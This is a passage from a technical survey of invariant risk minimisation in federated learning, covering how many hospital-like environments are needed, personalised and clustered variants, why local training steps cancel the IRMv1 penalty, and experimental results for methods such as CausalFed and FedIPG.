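Arjovsky and colleagues warn, however, that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that IRM needs. For example, one could split the pooled data of the two-bit model into examples where digit and colour agree and examples where they conflict. The digit matches the label in 94% of the first group and 35% of the second, so the invariant feature now looks spurious.

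Clients that label data differently cause a similar problem. Suppose the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time at one hospital and 25% at another, because the first uses laboratory results and the second uses doctors' readings. The best weight for the digit is 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second. A compromise weight of 0.65 has derivatives of $-0.0975$ and $+0.0975$, whose squares add up to 0.019. This is about twice the penalty on the colour-only predictor in the original task, so IRMv1 would penalise the useful feature more than the spurious one.

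*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) shows that IRM can overconstrain the predictor when the underlying relations differ between environments. Small differences may do little harm, however. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that an approximately invariant relation in the data should lead to an approximately invariant solution, because the IRM objective changes smoothly with the data.

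Finally, clients drop out. A hospital that stops responding no longer contributes a penalty term, and its patients become a population the model has not trained on. Cui, Yu and Li observe in *Federated Causally Invariant Feature Learning* that existing federated feature-selection methods cannot handle the out-of-distribution problem that arises when many clients do not actively participate. Losing clients does more harm if they have something in common, such as old equipment, because the remaining clients are then more alike.

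### The first count for linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a result on the number of environments for linear models. In their setting, the label is a linear function of hidden invariant variables, plus noise that is independent of them. The inputs are a linear mixture of these variables and spurious ones, which may be correlated with the noise. There are $d$ inputs, and the representation is a matrix of rank $r$, so it passes on $r$ independent combinations of them.

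Their Theorem 9 states that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided there are at least about

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and they are varied enough. The exact requirement, called linear general position, is that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e]$ from the different environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Here $\epsilon^e$ is the noise in the label. Each suitable environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that the requirement fails only in exceptional cases, such as exact duplicates.

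Suppose 30 inputs mix 10 invariant and 20 spurious dimensions. A representation that keeps all 10 invariant dimensions has rank 10 and needs $30 - 10 + 3 = 23$ environments, while one of rank 1 needs 59. Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that a representation needs fewer environments when it discards less information.

The number of environments required becomes impractical for raw images. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs, so a representation of rank 10 would need about 4,500 environments, even if only 30 underlying dimensions matter. Rosenfeld and colleagues call such a requirement extreme. They also object that the theorem does not connect the rank to the IRM objective, so it does not guarantee that solving the IRM problem gives a good predictor.

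The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, there are two inputs and the invariant representation has rank 1. The formula therefore gives three environments, but two were enough to single out the regression on $X_1$.

### A sharper threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a lower requirement for classification and proved that IRM fails below it. They used the model from their nonlinear result, with $d_e$ Gaussian spurious features centred at $\mu_e$ or $-\mu_e$ depending on the label. Here the variance of these features, $\sigma_e^2$, may differ between environments, and the inputs are a linear mixture of all the features.

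With $E$ training environments, there are two cases:

- If $E > d_e$, any linear representation that meets the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. This holds under mild conditions, which rule out, for example, an environment whose centre is exactly the average of two others.
- If $E \leq d_e$ and the centres are linearly independent, some representation that includes spurious features also meets the constraint. It has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM prefers it.

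The construction behind the second case looks for a combination of spurious features that has the same best coefficient in every environment. Let $p$ be a vector of length 1 such that

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \tilde{\mu} \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ is a single number, as large as possible. There are $E$ equations and $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists when $E$ is no larger than $d_e$. The combined feature $p \cdot z_e$, where $z_e$ is the vector of spurious features, has mean $\sigma_e^2\tilde{\mu}$ for one label, mean $-\sigma_e^2\tilde{\mu}$ for the other, and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The best coefficient for separating two such groups is the distance between their means divided by the variance:

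$$\frac{2\sigma_e^2\tilde{\mu}}{\sigma_e^2} = 2\tilde{\mu}$$

The environment cancels out, so the same classifier is optimal in every environment for a representation that consists of the invariant features and this combination. This representation also contains more information about the label than the invariant features alone, which lowers its risk.

A model could even drop the invariant features and keep only the spurious combination. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, unless one label is much more common than the other, this predictor makes fewer errors than the best invariant one in every environment where the signal strength of the spurious combination, $\sigma_e\tilde{\mu}$, exceeds that of the invariant features, $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$.

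### Five hospitals and 20 spurious dimensions

Suppose the images have 20 spurious dimensions, and each of five hospitals leaves its own mark in one of them. The mark might come from the portable machine at the first hospital, and from the way staff position very ill patients at the second. Each mark is linked to the diagnosis at its own hospital and is noise at the other four. Its centre is $\sqrt{20}$ (about 4.5), and the noise has variance 1. The two diagnoses are equally common, and the invariant features have a signal strength of 1, so a classifier that uses only those features has an accuracy of 84.1%.

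No single mark meets the IRM constraint, because each is useful at only one hospital. But the sum of all five, divided by $\sqrt{5}$ to keep the variance at 1, works equally well everywhere. At each hospital, one term carries the signal and the other four add noise. At all five hospitals, the signal strength is $\tilde{\mu} = \sqrt{20}/\sqrt{5} = 2$ and the best coefficient is 4.

The other 15 dimensions contain no information about the label at any of the five hospitals, so their best coefficient is zero at every hospital. A representation can therefore include them too without violating the constraint. In total, $20 + 1 - 5 = 16$ independent combinations of spurious features satisfy the constraint, though only one is useful for prediction.

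The next table shows the effect of adding hospitals with marks of the same strength. The last column is the accuracy at a new hospital where one of the known marks has the opposite relation to the diagnosis.

| Hospitals | Marks only, training | IRM solution, training | IRM solution, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 95.8% | 28.2% |
| 20 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 50.0% |
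| 21 | Violates the constraint | 84.1% | 84.1% |

With five hospitals, a predictor that ignores the lungs is more accurate in training than the invariant one. This advantage shrinks as hospitals join, because the sum includes more noise. But even with 20 hospitals, the IRM solution still uses the marks and does no better than guessing at the new hospital. A 21st hospital cannot have an independent mark, because all 20 dimensions are already in use. Unless its marks fit the same sum, the shared coefficient is wrong there, which leaves only the invariant features for IRM to use.

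The error rates are the same at all the training hospitals, so penalising differences in risk between them would not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for environments with equal variances.

The type of hospital matters as well as the number. Accuracy at the new hospital rises from 9.0% to only 13.1% if a sixth hospital has a mark as strong as the others, but to 75.4% if the sixth hospital's mark is faint, with a centre of 0.5 instead of 4.5. The combined feature must work as well at the sixth hospital as at the others, and the marks there are of little use for prediction, so $\tilde{\mu}$ falls from 2 to 0.49. A federation may therefore gain more from recruiting one site where the suspected shortcut barely works than several where it works well in different ways.

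Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM performed much like ERM and failed when that relation reversed. With more than six, it did far better after the reversal. In a few runs it found the invariant solution with exactly six environments, possibly because the misleading solution is then a single point that training can easily miss.

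Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully. In their simulations with randomly drawn centres and a variance of 1, the purely spurious predictor lost its advantage at roughly $d_e - d_c$ environments, where $d_e$ is the number of spurious dimensions and $d_c$ the number of invariant ones. For 20 spurious and three invariant dimensions, this comes to about 17 hospitals.

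The guarantee depends on the Gaussian model even with more than $d_e$ environments. The two-bit model has only one spurious feature, but Kamath and colleagues' colour-reliant solution remains a solution for any number of environments.

### Why two environments can be enough

Coloured MNIST has only two training environments, and IRM learned to rely mainly on the digit. This is consistent with the threshold because colour is the task's only spurious feature, so there are more environments than spurious features.

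The number of spurious features does not fully explain such successes. Arjovsky and colleagues' synthetic regressions had ten effects of the label and only three training environments, yet IRM recovered the coefficients well. Extending the three-variable example shows how this can happen. Let $Y$ have ten effects, each equal to $Y$ plus its own noise of variance 1, and consider a predictor with weight $a$ on $X_1$ and weights $b_1, \dots, b_{10}$ on the effects. If $s$ is the sum of the ten weights, the derivative inside the penalty is

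$$\sigma^2\left[(a + s)^2 + s^2 - a - 2s\right] + \sum_j b_j^2$$

The last term does not depend on $\sigma^2$. If the derivative is zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, the bracket must be zero, and so must the sum of squares, which makes every $b_j$ zero. Two environments are enough here for any number of effects, because a single number, $\sigma^2$, controls how all the spurious relations change.

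The same is true in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model if the centres all lie in one direction and differ only in their distance from zero. Their threshold applies when each environment's centre lies in a new direction. The number of hospitals needed therefore depends on how many independent ways the shortcuts vary. If hospitals differ only in how often they use portable machines, two or three might be enough, even if those machines affect many features of an image. If every hospital has its own software, protocols and patient mix, each new one may add a new shortcut along with its data.

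More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues believe that two environments are enough in problems where the expected label given the representation can match in both only if the representation has captured the causal relation. They also hoped to prove how many environments nonlinear models need, but could not find a suitable version of general position. A later result by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests that no simple count exists for nonlinear representations, because what matters is how much of the space of possible environments the training data cover.

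### Hospitals that fall into clusters

All these counts depend on the same relation holding for every client. Hospitals may instead fall into groups, for example if some take their labels from laboratory tests and others from doctors' readings. The same signs in the lung would matter in both groups, but they would imply different label probabilities.

Murata, Nitanda and Suzuki (2025), in *Clustered Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend IRM to this situation. They learn one representation for all environments and a separate classifier for each cluster. Nobody needs to know in advance which environment belongs to which cluster, since the method identifies the clusters and the invariant features at the same time. The number of training environments it needs is of order

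$$d_{sp} + K^2$$

where $d_{sp}$ is the number of spurious dimensions and $K$ the number of clusters.

For 20 spurious dimensions and three clusters, this expression equals 29. Running linear IRM separately in three known clusters would take 21 hospitals in each, 63 in all. Sharing the representation reduces the number needed because a hospital in one cluster also helps to rule out spurious features for the others. The expression omits a constant factor, so it shows how the requirement grows, not how many hospitals to recruit. With more than four clusters, the $K^2$ term is larger than the 20 for the spurious features.

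Murata and colleagues also report numerical experiments that support the method. A hospital that joins later still has to find out which cluster's classifier to use, and would probably need some labelled images of its own to do so.

### Features that matter only to some clients

A children's hospital might rely on signs that rarely occur in adults. Tang, Guo and Zhang (2022), in *Exploiting Personalized Invariance for Better Out-of-distribution Generalization in Federated Learning*, point out that IRM that treats each client as an environment would discard these signs along with the spurious features, because neither has the same relation to the label at every client.

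Tang and colleagues distinguish differences between clients from differences between the contexts within one client, such as images from its own cameras and images from the web. A feature is a personalised invariant feature if its relation to the label is the same in all of one client's contexts, whatever happens at other clients. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of clients have such features, each with at least $\delta$ of information about the label. They state that personalised representations are then at least $p\delta$ more informative on average than the shared one. The extra features must add information that the shared ones lack, or the gain could be zero.

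Their method, PerInvFL, trains a global model $\nu$ with IRMv1, treating each client as an environment. Each client $i$ also trains a personal model $\theta_i$ by minimising

$$L_{IRM}(\theta_i;\ \text{contexts of client } i) + \beta\,\|\theta_i - \nu\|^2$$

The first part is the IRMv1 objective with the client's own contexts as environments, which should remove features that are spurious for that client. The second part keeps the personal model close to the global one, because a single client has little data and few contexts. The server averages only the clients' updates to the global model.

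Tang and colleagues extend the linear count to this case. With 30 inputs and a global representation of rank 10, the method needs 23 varied clients. If one client has five additional invariant dimensions, guaranteeing the lowest possible error for that client also requires $30 - 15 + 2 = 17$ contexts within it. Few hospitals could divide their data into 17 suitably different parts. With fewer contexts and a well-chosen $\beta$, the theorem still guarantees invariance, but not the lowest error.

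The experiments had four clients and three tasks. In the first two tasks, the researchers coloured handwritten digits or pictures of clothing and rotated each client's images by a different angle to imitate personal style. In the third, they placed photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds and gave each client different species. The misleading cue, colour or background, matched the label between 80% and 95% of the time in training and between 10% and 50% at test. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over the five test settings.

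| Method | Digits | Clothing | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 37.5 | 30.8 | 58.2 |
| Worst-case training | 41.4 | 41.5 | 64.4 |
| IRM, clients as environments | 51.6 | 50.2 | 64.1 |
| PerInvFL | 52.8 | 52.3 | 74.0 |

On the digit and clothing tasks, IRM and PerInvFL barely beat the 50% accuracy of random guessing. They no longer relied on colour, but they had learned little else. The bird task is better evidence, since PerInvFL beat the next best method by almost ten percentage points.

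It is less clear why the local IRM penalty worked. Each client had only one training context, and with a single environment every representation can meet the IRM constraint, so in theory the penalty could not identify spurious features. Yet when Tang and colleagues replaced the local IRM objective with the ordinary loss and kept the pull towards the global model, accuracy in the hardest setting fell from 53.5% to 31.2% on digits and from 71.2% to 56.8% on birds. The penalty may simply have stopped the personal models from adapting too closely to their local data.

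In *Causality Inspired Federated Learning for OOD Generalization*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also object that a shared representation keeps only the causal features common to all clients. Their system, FedUni, keeps the union of the clients' causal features instead of the intersection. A large feature extractor learns to detect every type of causal feature found at any client, and a compressor then discards those that are inactive in a particular input. An image of an adult would activate few of the features learned at the children's hospital, but a new hospital that treats children could use them straight away. With PerInvFL, those features would remain in one client's personal model.

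A feature that occurs at only one client is hard to verify, because its relation to the label can't be checked at other clients. In the example with five hospitals, each hospital's mark would look like a causal feature that only that hospital has. FedUni therefore tests features within a client, using a generator that alters the client's data to produce counterfactual examples that simulate a shift in distribution. Zhang and colleagues report significantly better out-of-distribution performance, but the method's success depends on whether the generator changes the features that are spurious.

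### Keeping some of the varying features

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FedSDWC*, assume that a network can never perfectly separate invariant from varying features, so some information about the object ends up among the varying ones. Their model therefore uses both types of feature.

FedSDWC first splits an image's features into a mostly invariant part $x_s$ and a mostly varying part $x_z$. From these it infers two hidden factors, $s$ for the content of the image, such as an animal's shape, and $z$ for circumstances such as the background. IRM would try to discard $z$, but FedSDWC allows a weak causal link from $z$ to $s$ so that information about content that ended up in $z$ can still contribute to the prediction.

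An additional loss keeps this link weak. During training, the model adds random noise to the varying features and compares its predictions before and after:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ic} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(y \mid x_s, x_z)\ \|\ q(y \mid x_s, x_z + \alpha\epsilon)\right)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\alpha$ sets its strength, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The loss is high if a small change in the background changes the predicted label. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the influence of the varying features. Each client trains on its own data, and the server combines the models with FedAvg.

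Instead of a minimum number of clients, Huang and colleagues derive a bound on the error in a new environment. The bound is proportional to the variance of the noise in the images and to a measure of how badly the clients represent that environment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla \sum_k w_k \log \frac{p_k}{\tilde{p}}\right\|$$

In this expression, $p_k$ is the distribution of the hidden factors at client $k$, $\tilde{p}$ is their distribution in the new environment, and $w_k$ is the client's weight in the average. Deviations in opposite directions can cancel, so a varied group of clients can represent a new environment that resembles none of them. The bound can become infinite if the clients leave part of the new environment uncovered, so coverage matters more than the number of clients, as it does with nonlinear IRM.

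The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, split so that clients had very different mixes of categories. The researchers tested the models on clean images and on images with 19 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. FedSDWC had an average accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 83.5% for FedICON, the next best method, and 53.4% for FedAvg. FedIIR, a federated method that looks for invariant features, reached 53.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, FedSDWC's lead over FedICON was 8.1 percentage points.

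These results are weak evidence about spurious correlations, because blur and fog make images harder to recognise without reversing a misleading cue. FedSDWC also alters the frequency content of its training images, which may explain some of its robustness to blur and noise. The comparison of different links between $z$ and $s$ is more informative. The weak link gave better accuracy on shifted data than either a full link or none. It was also the best at detecting images from unfamiliar categories on four of five external collections, while the full link did better on the fifth, a collection of textures.

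## Computing the penalty in a federated round

Each penalty in IRMv1 depends on data from only one environment. If each client is an environment, it can compute its penalty without seeing other clients' data. The result is the same as in central training if clients take one step per round, but the penalty loses its effect if they train for many steps between rounds.

### One term per client

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $R_k(\theta)$ for the risk on client $k$, and $s_k(\theta)$ for the derivative of that risk with respect to a multiplier on the model's output, taken at 1. The IRMv1 objective is then a sum over clients:

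$$L(\theta) = \sum_k f_k(\theta), \qquad f_k(\theta) = R_k(\theta) + \lambda\, s_k(\theta)^2$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and client $k$ can compute its own part from its own data:

$$\nabla f_k = \nabla R_k + 2\lambda\, s_k \nabla s_k$$

If $m$ clients each take one step of size $\eta$ from the shared model and the server averages the results with equal weights, the new model is

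$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{m} \sum_k \nabla f_k(\theta_t)$$

This is one step of ordinary gradient descent on $L$ with step size $\eta/m$. Federated and central training therefore produce the same sequence of models.

The equal weights matter because FedSGD normally weights clients by their number of examples, which can shrink the penalty. Suppose two hospitals follow the two-bit model. Colour is wrong 10% of the time at the large hospital and 20% of the time at the small one, and the large hospital has nine times as many images. The best colour-only predictor on the pooled data is $0.78X_2$, which has derivatives of $-0.016$ at the large hospital and $0.140$ at the small one. The predictor's average penalty is 0.0100 with equal weights but only 0.0022 with weights by size, because nearly all the evidence against colour comes from the small hospital and weighting by size removes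 most of it.

The sum also no longer splits into one term per client if one environment is spread over several clients, such as all the phones in one country. The penalty is then the square of the group's average derivative, which differs from the average of the phones' squared derivatives. This can be solved with one extra exchange, in which each phone sends its $s_k$, a single number, and the server returns the group's average $\bar{s}$. Each phone then uses $2\lambda\,\bar{s}\,\nabla s_k$ as the penalty part of its gradient.

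### The round as an algorithm

With one client per environment, a round has five steps:

1. The server sends the current model $\theta_t$ to the clients.
2. Each client computes its ordinary loss and the derivative $s_k$ on its own data.
3. Each client computes the gradient of $R_k + \lambda s_k^2$ with respect to all the parameters.
4. Each client sends this gradient to the server.
5. The server averages the gradients with equal weights, takes one step and starts the next round.

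A client's message is the same size as in FedSGD, but the client takes longer to compute it because it has to differentiate $s_k$, which is already a derivative. If clients use mini-batches, they need the two-batch estimate of the squared derivative. The averaged gradient then equals the central one in expectation but not in every round. The same is true if the server picks a random subset of clients, provided each is equally likely to be chosen.

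The main cost is communication, because the exact version of IRMv1 gives up the saving in rounds that local steps bring to FedAvg.

### Why local training removes the penalty

If a client trains until it finds the model with the lowest risk on its own data, no rescaling of the output can improve that model, so $s_k$ is zero. The model therefore minimises both the ordinary loss and the penalty. It also minimises $R_k + \lambda s_k^2$ for every value of $\lambda$, so the client gets the same model with the penalty as without it.

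The two-bit model shows what happens when the server averages such models. Let $a$ and $b$ be the averages of $X_1Y$ and $X_2Y$ on a client. With half the squared error as the loss, the client's best linear predictor has the weights

$$w_1 = \frac{a(1-b^2)}{1-a^2b^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{b(1-a^2)}{1-a^2b^2}$$

The digit gives $a = 0.5$ at both clients. Colour gives $b = 0.8$ at the first and $b = 0.6$ at the second.

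| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Derivative, client 1 | Derivative, client 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for client 1 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Best for client 2 | 0.35 | 0.49 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.28 | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pooled ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Digit only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is almost the same as the ERM predictor. When the colours reverse, it is wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.996, slightly worse than ERM's 0.985. Further rounds do not help, because each client returns to its own optimum. The penalty looks satisfied on every model the clients send back, and the violation appears only when the clients evaluate the averaged model. A federation that monitors the penalty should therefore measure it at the start of a round.

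Averaging removes some differences between clients. *Every Client Is an Environment* writes the strength of the spurious relation at client $k$ as $\bar{c} + \delta r_k$, where $r_k$ is $+1$ for half the clients and $-1$ for the rest. In its analysis, the confounding that remains after averaging depends on the common part $\bar{c}$ and not on the deviations. In the two-bit model the common part is 0.7 and the deviation is 0.1, so averaging leaves most of the spurious relation in place.

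Starting from an invariant model does not help either. The ellipse of predictors with zero penalty at a client contains both the digit predictor and the client's own optimum. On this ellipse the risk equals $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}(aw_1 + bw_2)$, so it falls steadily along a path from the digit predictor to the optimum. At the first client it falls from 0.375 to 0.161 while the penalty stays at zero. The violation is detectable only from the second client's data, to which the first client has no access.

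### How many local steps are too many?

A rough calculation shows how quickly the penalty weakens. Treat $s_k$ as a linear function of the parameters and consider the penalty's effect alone. One local step multiplies $s_k$ by $1 - q$, where $q = 2\eta\lambda\|\nabla s_k\|^2$. As $s_k$ shrinks, each further step has less to correct. Averaged over $K$ local steps, the penalty acts as if its weight were

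$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1 - (1-q)^K}{2\eta K \|\nabla s_k\|^2}$$

For $K = 1$, the effective weight equals $\lambda$. When $K$ is larger and $q$ is between 0 and 1, the effective weight cannot exceed $1/(2\eta K\|\nabla s_k\|^2)$, however large $\lambda$ is. Near the digit predictor, $\|\nabla s_k\|^2$ is 0.41 at the first client, so ten local steps of size 0.01 limit the effective weight to about 12. This is far below the roughly 87 at which the digit predictor overtakes ERM. Smaller or fewer local steps can close this gap.

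Research on federated optimisation had already found the same problem for ordinary losses. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) gives a linear regression example in which FedAvg with a small constant step size reaches the optimum if clients take one step, but converges to the wrong solution if they take more. *FedSplit* (2020) shows that FedAvg's fixed point need not minimise the joint objective when clients take several steps. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) reports that, for least squares, the fixed point depends mainly on $\eta(K-1)$, the step size times the number of steps after the first.

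*What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) derives the exact resting point for quadratic losses. It is a weighted average of the clients' optima $x_k^\star$, with the matrix weights

$$C_k = I - (I - \eta A_k)^K$$

where $A_k$ is the curvature of client $k$'s loss. With one step, $C_k = \eta A_k$ and the average is the pooled optimum. With very many steps, $C_k$ approaches the identity matrix and the result is the plain average. For ordinary training in the two-bit model, this changes the weights only from (0.29, 0.60) to (0.28, 0.60), so local steps do almost no harm. For IRMv1 the same change in procedure moves the solution from near the digit predictor to near ERM.

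Local steps are harmless if all clients have the same optimum, because, as Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024) note in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, a shared optimum remains a fixed point for any number of steps. Clients with different spurious correlations share an optimum only if the model can no longer use the spurious features. Patel and colleagues also describe mini-batch SGD, in which a client computes all its gradients at the shared model instead of updating the model between them. Differences between clients do not distort this method. For IRMv1, a hospital with spare computing time could therefore use that time to estimate one gradient more accurately.

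### Tests of local training

In *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation*, Back de Luca, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested local steps directly. Their method, Fed-IRM, adds the IRMv1 penalty to each client's loss and averages the models as FedAvg does. The task was to recognise handwritten digits. Each client's images were rotated by a different angle between 0° and 60°, and the test images were rotated by 75°. Clients also randomly rotated their training images by up to 45° either way.

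Fed-IRM's accuracy on the new angle was 91.1% with one local step but 11% with 200, about chance level for ten digits. FedAvg without the penalty reached 98.0% with 200 local steps and, in a separate experiment, 97.4% with only two rounds of 128,000 steps each. The rotation task is easy for ordinary training, so the penalty must have caused the failure.

The failure was worse than the two-bit model predicts, because returning to ERM would have given an accuracy near 98%. Back de Luca and colleagues suspect that the penalty is very sensitive to the difference between a local update and the true gradient of the joint objective. They found the penalty so hard to tune that they dropped Fed-IRM from their other experiments.

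Even the one-step version was less accurate than central IRM, which reached 98.3% with the same rotations. The Adam optimiser may be one reason. It rescales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients, so if each client runs its own Adam, the average of their updates differs from a central Adam update. The equality with central training holds for plain gradient steps, or if the clients send gradients and the server runs Adam.

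Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, gave most clients data from several environments, which avoided the problem of having only one per client. Each client computed the IRM penalty across its own environments, and the server averaged the models. The table gives percentage accuracy for ordinary training (ERM) and IRM, first with all data in one place and then with 100 clients that had either the same mix of environments or very different mixes.

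| Dataset | ERM, central | IRM, central | ERM, same mix | IRM, same mix | ERM, different mixes | IRM, different mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 94 | 92 | 95 | 92 | 96 | 86 |
| CelebA (faces) | 77 | 89 | 61 | 71 | 52 | 74 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from several hospitals) | 90 | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| IWildCam (camera traps) | 34 | 32 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
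| CivilComments (online comments) | 54 | 64 | 36 | 59 | 35 | 53 |

IRM was clearly better than ERM on CelebA and CivilComments, where the test data are a subgroup of the training population. In their written summary, Bai and colleagues credit only another method with beating ERM on CelebA in the federated setting, but their results table shows that IRM did too. IRM was worse than ERM on PACS and the camera traps, where the test environments were new, and the gap on PACS widened as the clients became more different from one another. The two methods performed equally on the hospital data.

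This design needs clients that have data from several environments and know which environment each example comes from. Bai and colleagues state that with only one environment per client, all the methods they adapted in this way reduce to ordinary federated training. For IRM, this agrees with the derivation above if clients train to convergence. If they take fewer steps, the penalty still affects the path of training.

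The name is easy to confuse with FedIRM, a semi-supervised method for medical images that is unrelated to invariant risk minimisation. The "IRM" in FedIRM stands for "inter-client relation matching".

### CausalFed computes the penalty on the server

In *Towards Causal Federated Learning for Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*, Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021) proposed CausalFed, which divides the work between clients and server differently. Clients keep their raw data but send the server each example's representation and label. The server applies the classifier, computes each client's loss and gradient-norm penalty, adds them up and sends the resulting gradient back to the clients, which use it to update their networks.

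Because the server computes all the penalties at the same model, no client can satisfy its own penalty by increasing those of the others. However, CausalFed gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. In the hospital example, the labels are diagnoses, and a representation may contain enough detail to reconstruct part of an X-ray. The size of the messages also grows with the number of examples, whereas in FedSGD it depends only on the size of the model.

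Francis and colleagues tested the method on Coloured MNIST, with two clients and 2,000 images per client, and on rotated versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In the rotated tasks, the clients' images were rotated by 0° to 60° and the test images by 75° and 90°. They also tried a second loss, random matching, which pairs examples from different clients at random and penalises the distance between their representations. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

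| Method | Coloured MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Rotated Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 11.0 | 82.7 | 72.0 |
| CausalFed, ERM loss | 10.2 | 82.9 | 71.6 |
| CausalFed, IRM loss | 60.3 | 89.1 | 73.9 |
| CausalFed, random matching | 65.6 | 90.2 | 74.6 |

On Coloured MNIST, FedAvg relied almost entirely on colour. The IRM version did not, since its accuracy was nearly the same in training (59.3%) and at test (60.3%), but it was only ten points better than guessing. Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% with centralised training on 25,000 images per environment, so the small samples probably explain some of the difference. Random matching outperformed IRM on all three tasks, though it also needs representations from different clients in one place.

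The results on the rotated images are harder to interpret. On rotated MNIST, the IRM version was 80.2% accurate on the training angles and 89.1% accurate on the new ones. A model would normally do worse on angles outside its training range, and Francis and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also do not report how much the results varied between runs. This omission matters most for Fashion-MNIST, where the gain over FedAvg was only 1.9 points.

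### What the privacy test measured

Francis and colleagues argue that models based on causal features leak less information about their training data. They tested this with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training set. Guessing at random is right about half the time if members and non-members are equally common. The table gives the attack's accuracy in per cent, where lower is better.

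| Method | Coloured MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Rotated Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.2 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| CausalFed, ERM loss | 79.5 | 85.2 | 78.2 |
| CausalFed, IRM loss | 56.9 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| CausalFed, random matching | 58.6 | 68.3 | 57.6 |

The reductions are large, but a poorer fit to the training data could also explain them, besides causal features. Membership inference works best on models that have memorised their training examples, and the IRM models fitted theirs less closely, with a training accuracy of 59.3% on Coloured MNIST compared with 80.3% for FedAvg. Any method that fits the training data poorly would probably leak less too. A fairer test would compare models with the same training accuracy.

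The attack also does not test the main privacy weakness of CausalFed, which is that the server receives a representation and a label for every patient. The server therefore has no need to infer who was in the training set. The attack's low accuracy is relevant to outsiders who see the finished model, but it does not show that patients are protected from the server.

The researchers also tried two backdoor attacks, in which a malicious client plants a pattern that triggers a wrong prediction. In one, the attacker changed the colour of the top-left pixel and mislabelled the images. In the other, the attacker labelled sevens rotated by 15° as zeros. The researchers report that CausalFed resisted both attacks better than FedAvg, but give no figures.

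### A variant with shared data

Francis and colleagues acknowledge that sending representations raises privacy concerns, and offer an alternative called CausalFedGSD. The server needs its own dataset covering all the environments, and sends a random part of it to each client at the start. Each client then minimises the IRM loss, treating its private data as one environment and the shared data as another, and the server averages the models as usual. Neither representations nor labels leave the clients.

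The shared data let a client compare environments during local training, which it otherwise could not do. In the two-bit model, the first client's own optimum has a derivative of 0.11 on data like the second client's. If the shared data include such an environment, the penalty at that optimum is nonzero even at the first client, and local steps no longer remove it completely.

But the results were weaker than CausalFed's. The IRM version reached 52.3% on Coloured MNIST, barely better than guessing. It scored 83.1% on rotated MNIST, against 82.7% for FedAvg, and 70.2% on rotated Fashion-MNIST, against FedAvg's 72.0%. Suitable shared data is also difficult to find. A server that already had labelled X-rays from every kind of hospital could run IRM directly on those, and would need the federation only for additional data.

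### FedIPG penalises the product of weights and gradient

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence*, keep all data on the clients and take one gradient step per round. Their method, FedIPG, gives client $i$ the loss

$$f_i(w) = R_i(w) + \lambda\, \langle \nabla R_i(w), w \rangle^2$$

where $w$ now stands for all the model's parameters. For a linear model, the inner product is exactly the quantity that must be zero in Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues, so FedIPG and IRMv1 have the same penalty.

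For a neural network, the inner product is the derivative of the risk with respect to a factor that multiplies all the parameters, whereas IRMv1 uses the derivative with respect to a factor that multiplies only the output. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, so the inner product is $L$ times the IRMv1 derivative. FedIPG with weight $\lambda$ is therefore the same as IRMv1 with weight $L^2\lambda$. This equivalence is not exact if the network has bias terms.

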